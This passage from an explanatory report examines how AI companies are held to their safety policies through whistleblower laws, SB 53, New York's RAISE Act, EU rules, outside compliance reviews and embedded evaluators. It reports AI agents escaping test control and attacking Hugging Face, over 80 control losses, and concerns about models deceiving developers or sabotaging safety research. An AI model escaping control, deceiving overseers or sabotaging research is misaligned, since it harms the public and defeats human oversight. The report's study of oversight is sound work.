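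Countries such as Germany give workers more formal influence through works councils and seats on company boards. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code* recommends that AI companies try similar arrangements and cites Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology firm that gave employees stock with ten times the usual votes when it went public in 2021. *Shared Code* also warns that employees may lack the information to make good decisions, and that those with a lot of money at stake can't always be relied on to protect the public.

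Resignation usually requires the greatest sacrifice, and an employee can do it only once. Jack Poulson spent about a month asking for an explanation of Project Dragonfly, a censored search engine that Google was secretly building for China, before he resigned. His public campaign helped end the project. At OpenAI, resignations helped expose the exit agreements, but they also removed people who worried about safety from the meetings where the company discussed it. Carroll Wainwright left in June 2024, saying that his faith in OpenAI's nonprofit structure had "significantly waned". After leaving, he could speak more freely but no longer check whether the company was following its policy.

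### When breaking a policy isn't breaking the law

Most American whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct. If a company breaks its own policy but no law, an employee who reports it to the government may have no protection. In its survey *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), the Future of Life Institute asks companies separately whether their internal policies cover breaches of law, breaches of their safety framework, and credible safety concerns that may violate neither. An employee might be able to report all three internally but have legal protection only for reporting the first.

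California and the European Union now have protections that apply to AI, and Congress has considered a broader law.

| Law | Who is covered | For which disclosures | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees responsible for critical safety risks | Breaches of the act, and specific and substantial dangers from a catastrophic risk | Court orders against retaliation, and legal fees |
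| EU whistleblower rules | Current and former staff, applicants, contractors, shareholders and others | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act | Compensation, and the employer must justify a dismissal |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US bill) | People working for AI companies | Breaches of law, and substantial and specific dangers to public health, safety or national security | Double back pay, legal fees and access to federal court |

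SB 53 requires the largest developers to follow their published frameworks, so breaking a framework can also break the law. They must also provide an anonymous channel for reporting problems, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and report to officers and directors every quarter. AIWI found that OpenAI's policy didn't commit to the monthly updates or the quarterly reports, though the company may provide them anyway.

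The law still leaves out many people and concerns. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed the group of people it protects, so a sales engineer who noticed the preview might not qualify. The law's definition of catastrophic risk requires more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A tester who feared an attack that would kill thirty people would therefore need to show that the company had broken the act. A promise outside the framework, such as OpenAI's pledge of computing power for safety research, isn't covered merely because the company published it. And if the board weakens the framework before the preview starts, there may be no breach to report.

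The EU's whistleblower rules cover far more people. Protection for reports under the AI Act starts in August 2026, according to Longterm Wiki, a reference site. Under OpenAI's appendix for the EU, the company protects good-faith reports of possible breaches even when it is unclear how the law applies. Going to the press is protected only in limited circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act in time or the danger is imminent. Reports that a company policy was broken are protected only if the conduct may also breach EU law. The EU's code of practice for AI developers lists reminding staff of whistleblower protections every year as an example of a healthy risk culture.

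The American bill addresses the gap most directly, because it would protect employees who warn about serious dangers even when no law has been broken. Sayidali and colleagues use the Hugging Face incident as an example. If an employee had foreseen that OpenAI's model would break out of its test environment and had told the government, it is unclear whether current law would have protected them. The bill would also stop employers from forcing such disputes into private arbitration. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025. In June 2026, he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections, which would also cover contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. As of August, Congress had passed neither.

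Companies have resisted some of these measures. The Information's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and others lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets. Anthropic later endorsed SB 53.

The legal risk also depends on whom an employee tells first. The Supreme Court has held that Dodd-Frank, a financial law, doesn't protect people from retaliation if they report inside the company but not to the SEC. AIWI cites research that internal whistleblowers account for over 90 per cent of corporate retaliation cases under federal law. This may be partly because many people report internally first, as three quarters of SEC whistleblower award recipients did. AIWI advises insiders to see an independent lawyer before they escalate a serious concern.

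### The letter that executives signed too

On 28 July 2026, employees of several AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The statement asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Its website listed 1,171 signatories. A day after publication, Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, counted over 1,200.

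Unlike the right-to-warn letter, this one didn't set staff against their employers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed it. The letter explained that competition discouraged each company and country from slowing down alone. It didn't ask any company to pause or accuse one of breaking its policy, so signing it was much less risky than reporting an unauthorised preview. OpenAI endorsed the effort as a company, saying that the world would need to pace AI progress if it accelerated enough (quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

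John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed the statement because it would help create common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. This gives employees some support, because an engineer who suggests slowing down can now point out that the chief executive has publicly asked for the means to do so. But the statement doesn't commit its signatories to slow down once those means exist.

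In late September, OpenAI's president signed a White House accord with four commitments, including one to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. President Trump called the commitments "morally binding". It is unclear how much the letter contributed to the accord. OpenAI fired Balesni, Korbak and Wang two days later, and Koch argues that the firings show voluntary oversight is weak. If OpenAI's account is correct, the firings may show only that it enforces its confidentiality rules. Neither the letter nor the accord gave the three researchers a legal right to share information with an evaluator.

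### Equity, confidentiality and automation

When OpenAI withdrew its old exit terms, it protected shares that employees had already earned, but not those they would earn by staying. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* points out that OpenAI staff who can be dismissed at will may lose lucrative future payouts. Suppose the engineer expects $2 million over the next two years and thinks that reporting the preview carries a one in four chance of dismissal. The expected cost is $500,000, before counting any salary from a new job. The engineer would bear all of that cost, but most of the benefit would go to people who never learn of the report.

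Confidentiality makes it harder for others to check a warning. Kokotajlo kept his right to criticise OpenAI, but the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined still applied, so he could say he had lost confidence in the company without being free to publish all the evidence. A company can reasonably keep model weights and security flaws secret, since publishing them could cause the harm that the policy is meant to prevent. An agreement could protect those secrets and still let staff tell a regulator that a test had failed.

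Agreement among current staff is also weak evidence that a policy is sound, because people who think a company shouldn't build advanced AI are unlikely to apply, and those who lose faith in its safety work often leave. William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, two former OpenAI employees who signed the right-to-warn letter, later joined Anthropic. Such moves may improve safety at the new employer, but if three of four worried testers leave, the fourth may find it harder to object.

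The final limit is that a company may come to need its staff less. On 4 June 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the company's internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that agents completed 46 per cent of its research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks monitoring training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for the systems that run finished models.

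If people do all of a company's research and half of them walk out, half the work stops. If agents do 46 per cent of it, the same walkout stops only 27 per cent. OpenAI's 46 per cent figure doesn't show that agents do that share of its research, since it covers tasks of a certain length, and people still have to choose the projects and check the results. For now, automation may strengthen the position of the few engineers who can do what agents can't, because everyone else's work depends on theirs. But that group will shrink if agents keep improving, and a threat to leave already carries much less weight when it comes from a tester whose work an agent can do.

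Automation may also reduce the number of employees who can see that a policy has been broken. Agents already do well at monitoring training runs, and a person doing that job might be the first to notice that a model had become dangerous or that someone had skipped a test. If agents take over most of this work, only two or three people may be left who could notice, and the company could remove the last independent witnesses by dismissing them.

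## Laws and outside reviews that hold companies to their policies

If only two or three employees can see that a company has broken its policy, outsiders need their own ways of finding out. The easiest way is to compare what the company promised with what it publishes, although the company decides what to publish.

### Promises to the White House

In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, on matters such as testing models before release, protecting model weights and reporting on safety. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the companies on what they had disclosed by the end of 2024. The team split the commitments into 30 indicators, each quoting the original text. A company got one point for an indicator if its own documents showed that it had done what the text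 described, and zero otherwise. Two researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs, and the whole team settled their disagreements.

The average score was 52 per cent. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each scored 83 per cent, Google scored 80, and Meta and Amazon scored 67. Apple came last with 13 per cent, but it had signed only about five months before the cut-off.

Scores also varied widely between commitments. Companies averaged 92 per cent on marking AI-generated audio and images, partly because those that made no such content got the points automatically. The seven that did make it averaged 84 per cent. The average was 34 per cent for encouraging outsiders to report flaws and 17 per cent for protecting model weights, where eleven companies scored zero.

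A company could score zero on a commitment it had kept, because only one of the eight commitments was about publishing information. It could, for example, guard its model weights well without disclosing how. The method can also be too generous. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platform prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The scores don't measure whether the commitments changed what a company did.

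The two scorers initially agreed on 76 per cent of the pairs. This is only moderate agreement, since they would have agreed on about half by tossing coins. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to vague wording. For example, the companies promised to empower their "trust and safety teams", and only Google and Inflection got that point. If two researchers can disagree this often about the same documents, a company may honestly believe it has kept a promise that its critics think it has broken. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show that a company has met them, and that companies report on their progress, perhaps after six months.

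Newer scorecards use different methods. The Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index relies on experts' grades, and the institute also surveys companies about their internal policies. Unlike a yes-or-no indicator, experts' grades can reflect the difference between a well-funded safety team and a token one, but they are harder for others to reproduce. METR's December 2025 comparison records only what each safety framework contains, which is why xAI's conditions for halting deployment were rated more favourably there than in the institute's index. None of these scorecards is based on inspecting a company's internal files.

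### Turning a policy into a legal duty

California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to follow their own safety frameworks. It applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each company must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The framework must describe the company's approach to ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessments and the use of models inside the company.

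The law doesn't set T or S. A company that published the example policy would be legally required to withhold a model that passed T until S was in place. If it instead wrote that it would "consider appropriate safeguards" for such a model, it would be legally required only to consider them. An analysis for the California State Assembly said the bill took a "very light-touch approach" and was much narrower than the one the governor vetoed in 2024.

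Companies must review their frameworks every year, but they can change them at any time. Under Public.Law's text of *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a company that makes a material change has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. It could apparently drop a step from its framework on 1 April, release the model on 2 April and publish the change on 1 May. By the release date, it would have to publish a summary of its risk assessments and the other steps it had taken under its framework, so a careful reader might notice the missing step. Anthropic's promise to publish each new version by the day it takes effect is stricter than the law.

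The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Companies may redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but they must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years.

Only the state attorney general can sue for the law's penalties, which are at most $1 million per violation. A company that earned $5 million a day from a model would make that much in less than five hours. A large company probably has more to fear from the publicity, or from having to hand over its internal documents in a lawsuit.

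New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. It gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, whereas California usually gives them 15 days. It also creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator. The European Union's AI Act requires every provider of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which Meta refused to sign, or by other means.

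| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company must publish | Its framework, and a report with each new model | Its framework | Summaries where these help to reduce risk; the EU's AI Office gets the full documents |
| Must it follow its framework? | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it signs the code |
| How it can change the framework | At any time, if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days | In much the same way | At any time, if it sends the AI Office the new version with reasons |
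| Who enforces the rules | State attorney general | State attorney general | European Commission, under the AI Act |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Start date | January 2026 | Due in January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |

For a company with $50 billion in annual sales, the maximum European penalty would be $1.5 billion, 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation. The AI Office can also judge whether a company's safeguards are good enough. Under SB 53, California can penalise a company for breaking its framework but not for having a weak one.

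Federal law could still displace the state laws, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but his executive order can't repeal them. The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so it doesn't replace the state laws either. Duball calls the president's approach a "self-regulatory safety framework" in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. California was still checking the industry's compliance with state law that autumn, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

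### The first alleged breaches

The first public accusation that a company had broken SB 53 came about five weeks after the law took effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the High level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that the framework required safeguards to stop such a model from deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have them in place.

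OpenAI replied that a model needed these safeguards only if it could also work independently for long periods, and that this one couldn't. The company also called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the model's safety report (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). Because OpenAI had no definitive test for long-range autonomy, it relied on substitute tests and the judgment of its own experts, including its Safety Advisory Group.

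The Midas Project answered that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before releasing the model. This seems right even if OpenAI had always intended its reading, because a company that interprets its own rule on launch day has an interest in the result. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, but a safety framework isn't a contract with the public, and SB 53 doesn't specify how to resolve ambiguities. The attorney general's office wouldn't tell Nolan whether it was investigating, and the dispute hasn't led to any public finding that OpenAI broke the law.

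California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face incident and similar ones. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested its models under strict control, but "failed to comply with its own internal policies". The attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of AI agents. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. According to the complaint, OpenAI has also admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

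The complaint's title page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. Unfair competition law covers deceptive business practices in general, so the state can use it against a misleading promise even if the promise isn't part of an SB 53 framework. SB 53 might not have required OpenAI to report the attack. Its definition of a critical safety incident mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic damage. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if the deception materially increases the risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

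California accuses OpenAI of answering the state's subpoenas with public material, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages, according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026). No court has ruled on these allegations. If they are accurate, even a regulator that can demand documents couldn't get a detailed account of all the incidents the company knew about, which suggests that outsiders need access before something goes wrong.

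Four private advocacy organisations also sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX that same month. LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that they want to halt further development. They can't collect penalties under SB 53, so they are relying on unfair competition law, which lets private plaintiffs seek a court order if they have lost money or property. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies partly on the companies' own warnings, including one in Anthropic's stock-market filing that a catastrophe could exceed what the whole insurance industry can cover. Lawyers at AI companies may conclude that it is dangerous to publish candid statements about risk.

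### What an outside reviewer can see

In a third-party compliance review, an independent organisation checks whether a company follows its safety framework. Suppose a reviewer examines the company whose release committee saw only a slide reading "S in place, minor issues". The review will add nothing if the reviewer gets the same slide. With the original test report, the reviewer could see the successful attacks the slide left out.

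In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025), Homewood and colleagues examine how to arrange such reviews. They expect reviews to improve compliance and reassure people inside and outside the company. But reviews cost money, can damage a company's reputation, and give more people access to secrets they could leak. The paper describes minimal, more ambitious and comprehensive versions, so a company could start with a minimal review and expand it later.

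One of the two kinds of outside review in Anthropic's policy is a check on procedures that Anthropic commissions about once a year. The policy doesn't commit Anthropic to publishing the results.

The other review examines the substance of a Risk Report. Anthropic chooses the reviewers after consulting its board, and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve them. The reviewers need experience in testing for dangerous capabilities. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the people doing the review may have a financial interest in Anthropic, and those people can't be close relatives or partners of anyone who works there. The reviewers receive a version of the report from which Anthropic has removed only what it must withhold for legal reasons. They assess the report's evidence and reasoning, and whether the company was right to black out parts of the public version. They can publish criticism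 of Anthropic, including of how it handled the review, as long as they don't reveal confidential information.

These are good terms for a reviewer, but Anthropic has to hold such a review only in limited circumstances. The report must cover a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold for automating AI research, and must also be "significantly redacted". A report is significantly redacted if its public version leaves out so much that an outside safety researcher couldn't meaningfully judge its conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the trust can each decide that a report meets this condition. At least 200 employees see the full report, so some of them could object if the company wrongly denied removing anything important. The trust can also request a review of any report, but that review may be private.

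The timing also weakens the review. If the chief executive and the officer approve a report on 1 June and send it to the board that day, reviewers may receive it as late as 8 June. Anthropic will ask them to comment publicly within 30 days, by 8 July, when customers may have been using the model for more than five weeks. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the trust consider a report, and may later require this.

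Anthropic had already tried outside review on a smaller scale. In 2025, METR reviewed a pilot report on whether Claude Opus 4 might sabotage the work of people who relied on it. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but disagreed with parts of the argument. The review helped readers see where an informed outsider found the reasoning weak. But reviewers who need a company's permission have to consider whether the company will invite them back.

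Reviewers paid by the companies they review also have a reason to please them. Anthropic's policy gives an example of reviewers to avoid: teams whose revenue, reputation and success "depend entirely" on Anthropic and similar companies. Read literally, this would not exclude a firm that earned 80 per cent of its income from AI companies, even though such a firm would have a strong reason not to offend them. A regulator could instead choose the reviewers and charge the companies a fee. Reviewers would then have no reason to please a particular client, but the regulator would still need to find people who understood the models.

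*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes four levels of assurance, ranging from audits of limited duration to continuous checks designed to work even if a company tries to deceive the auditor. Stating the level would help readers judge how much to trust a clean result. At present, a company can announce an "independent review" regardless of how long the reviewer spent or what material they saw.

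### Evaluators inside the company

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a stricter law in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would place evaluators inside the leading AI companies, require risk assessments and outside testing, and let the government block risky training. Companies would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

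An evaluator who worked inside the company could learn things that a visiting reviewer wouldn't know to ask about. At the example company, the evaluator could notice in May that the laboratory exercise was running late, then attend the release meeting in June and ask why twenty "preview" customers already had the model. The evaluator could also see how the company used a model before any release, when nobody outside knows it exists. A reviewer who arrived in July would depend on what people had written down.

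The evaluator might also come to see things as the company does. Bank supervisors, who have long placed examiners inside large banks, face the same problem. An evaluator who eats lunch with the engineers every day, and might like to work for the company later, may give them the benefit of the doubt too often. A regulator could rotate evaluators between companies and restrict which jobs they take afterwards, but it would lose some of the knowledge that makes them useful.

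Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that end up serving the industry they regulate, often by keeping out competitors. The objection has some merit, because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. If evaluators, tests and paperwork cost $20 million a year, that would be 0.04 per cent of revenue for a company with $50 billion in sales and 4 per cent for one with $500 million.

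But Amodei's motives don't settle whether the proposal is good. Lawmakers could exempt smaller companies, as California did with its revenue threshold, or fund the evaluators with a levy on sales. The power to block training is harder to defend against Sacks's objection. A government that relied on the largest companies for expertise might block a newcomer's risky project more readily than theirs. Evaluators who could only observe and report would pose less of this danger, but they couldn't stop a launch.

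### Whether enforceable policies become vaguer

A company that faces penalties for breaking its own policy has a reason to make that policy easy to comply with. In its review of its first year under the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late. If a company's SB 53 framework set the same deadline, the company would be admitting a violation by disclosing the same delay. The law has an exception for statements made in good faith, but none for a company that tries in good faith to follow its framework and fails. The company's lawyers would probably advise it to promise "regular" tests instead of tests every three months.

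SB 53's small penalties weaken the incentive to write a vague framework. Suppose a precise framework gives a company a 10 per cent chance each year of a $1 million penalty, and a vague one reduces the chance to 1 per cent. The vague wording saves an expected $90,000 a year, which hardly matters to a company with at least $500 million in revenue. Lawsuits and bad publicity could cost much more. A higher maximum fine would strengthen the incentives both to comply and to use vague wording.

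The evidence from successive policies is mixed. Anthropic dropped its general commitment to pause in February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect. In its current policy, it recommends that the whole industry make "a strong argument" for safety at each threshold instead of using fixed safety levels, and acknowledges that developers may disagree about what counts as good risk assessment. The theory would predict this. But Anthropic gave other reasons for the change, and it had begun to loosen the text in October 2024, almost a year before California enacted the law, by replacing the fixed safety buffer with informal estimates. Some later changes also made the policy more precise. In July 2026, for example, Anthropic clarified when AI counts as having doubled the rate of progress.

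The White House commitments carried no penalties, yet their vague wording caused many of the disagreements between Wang and colleagues' scorers. This is further evidence that companies make vague commitments even without a legal threat. Vague wording is easier for governments and companies to agree on, and it lets both claim success.

At least two AI companies appear to separate their legal duties from their public promises. Anthropic says that it deals with laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance documents when their requirements differ from its scaling policy. OpenAI likewise keeps its document on legal obligations separate from its Preparedness Framework. Companies have a good reason to do this, since they may want their main policy to cover dangers that no law mentions. But outsiders may assume that the state can enforce the main policy, when the company's legal duty may come from the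 compliance document. A false statement about either document could still be illegal.

AI Lab Watch, a project that tracks AI companies' commitments, suggests that companies distinguish their plans from their binding commitments. A company could label every sentence in its framework as one or the other. Readers would then know that "we will not release a model that passes T unless safeguard S is in place" is binding, and that a target date for improving S is only a plan. Lawmakers could support this by requiring each framework to include some binding commitments with a named test and a pass mark, and by reducing penalties for companies that promptly report their own minor lapses. A company that finished a test three days late and promptly reported it would then face only a small penalty, so it would have less reason to remove the deadline from its framework.
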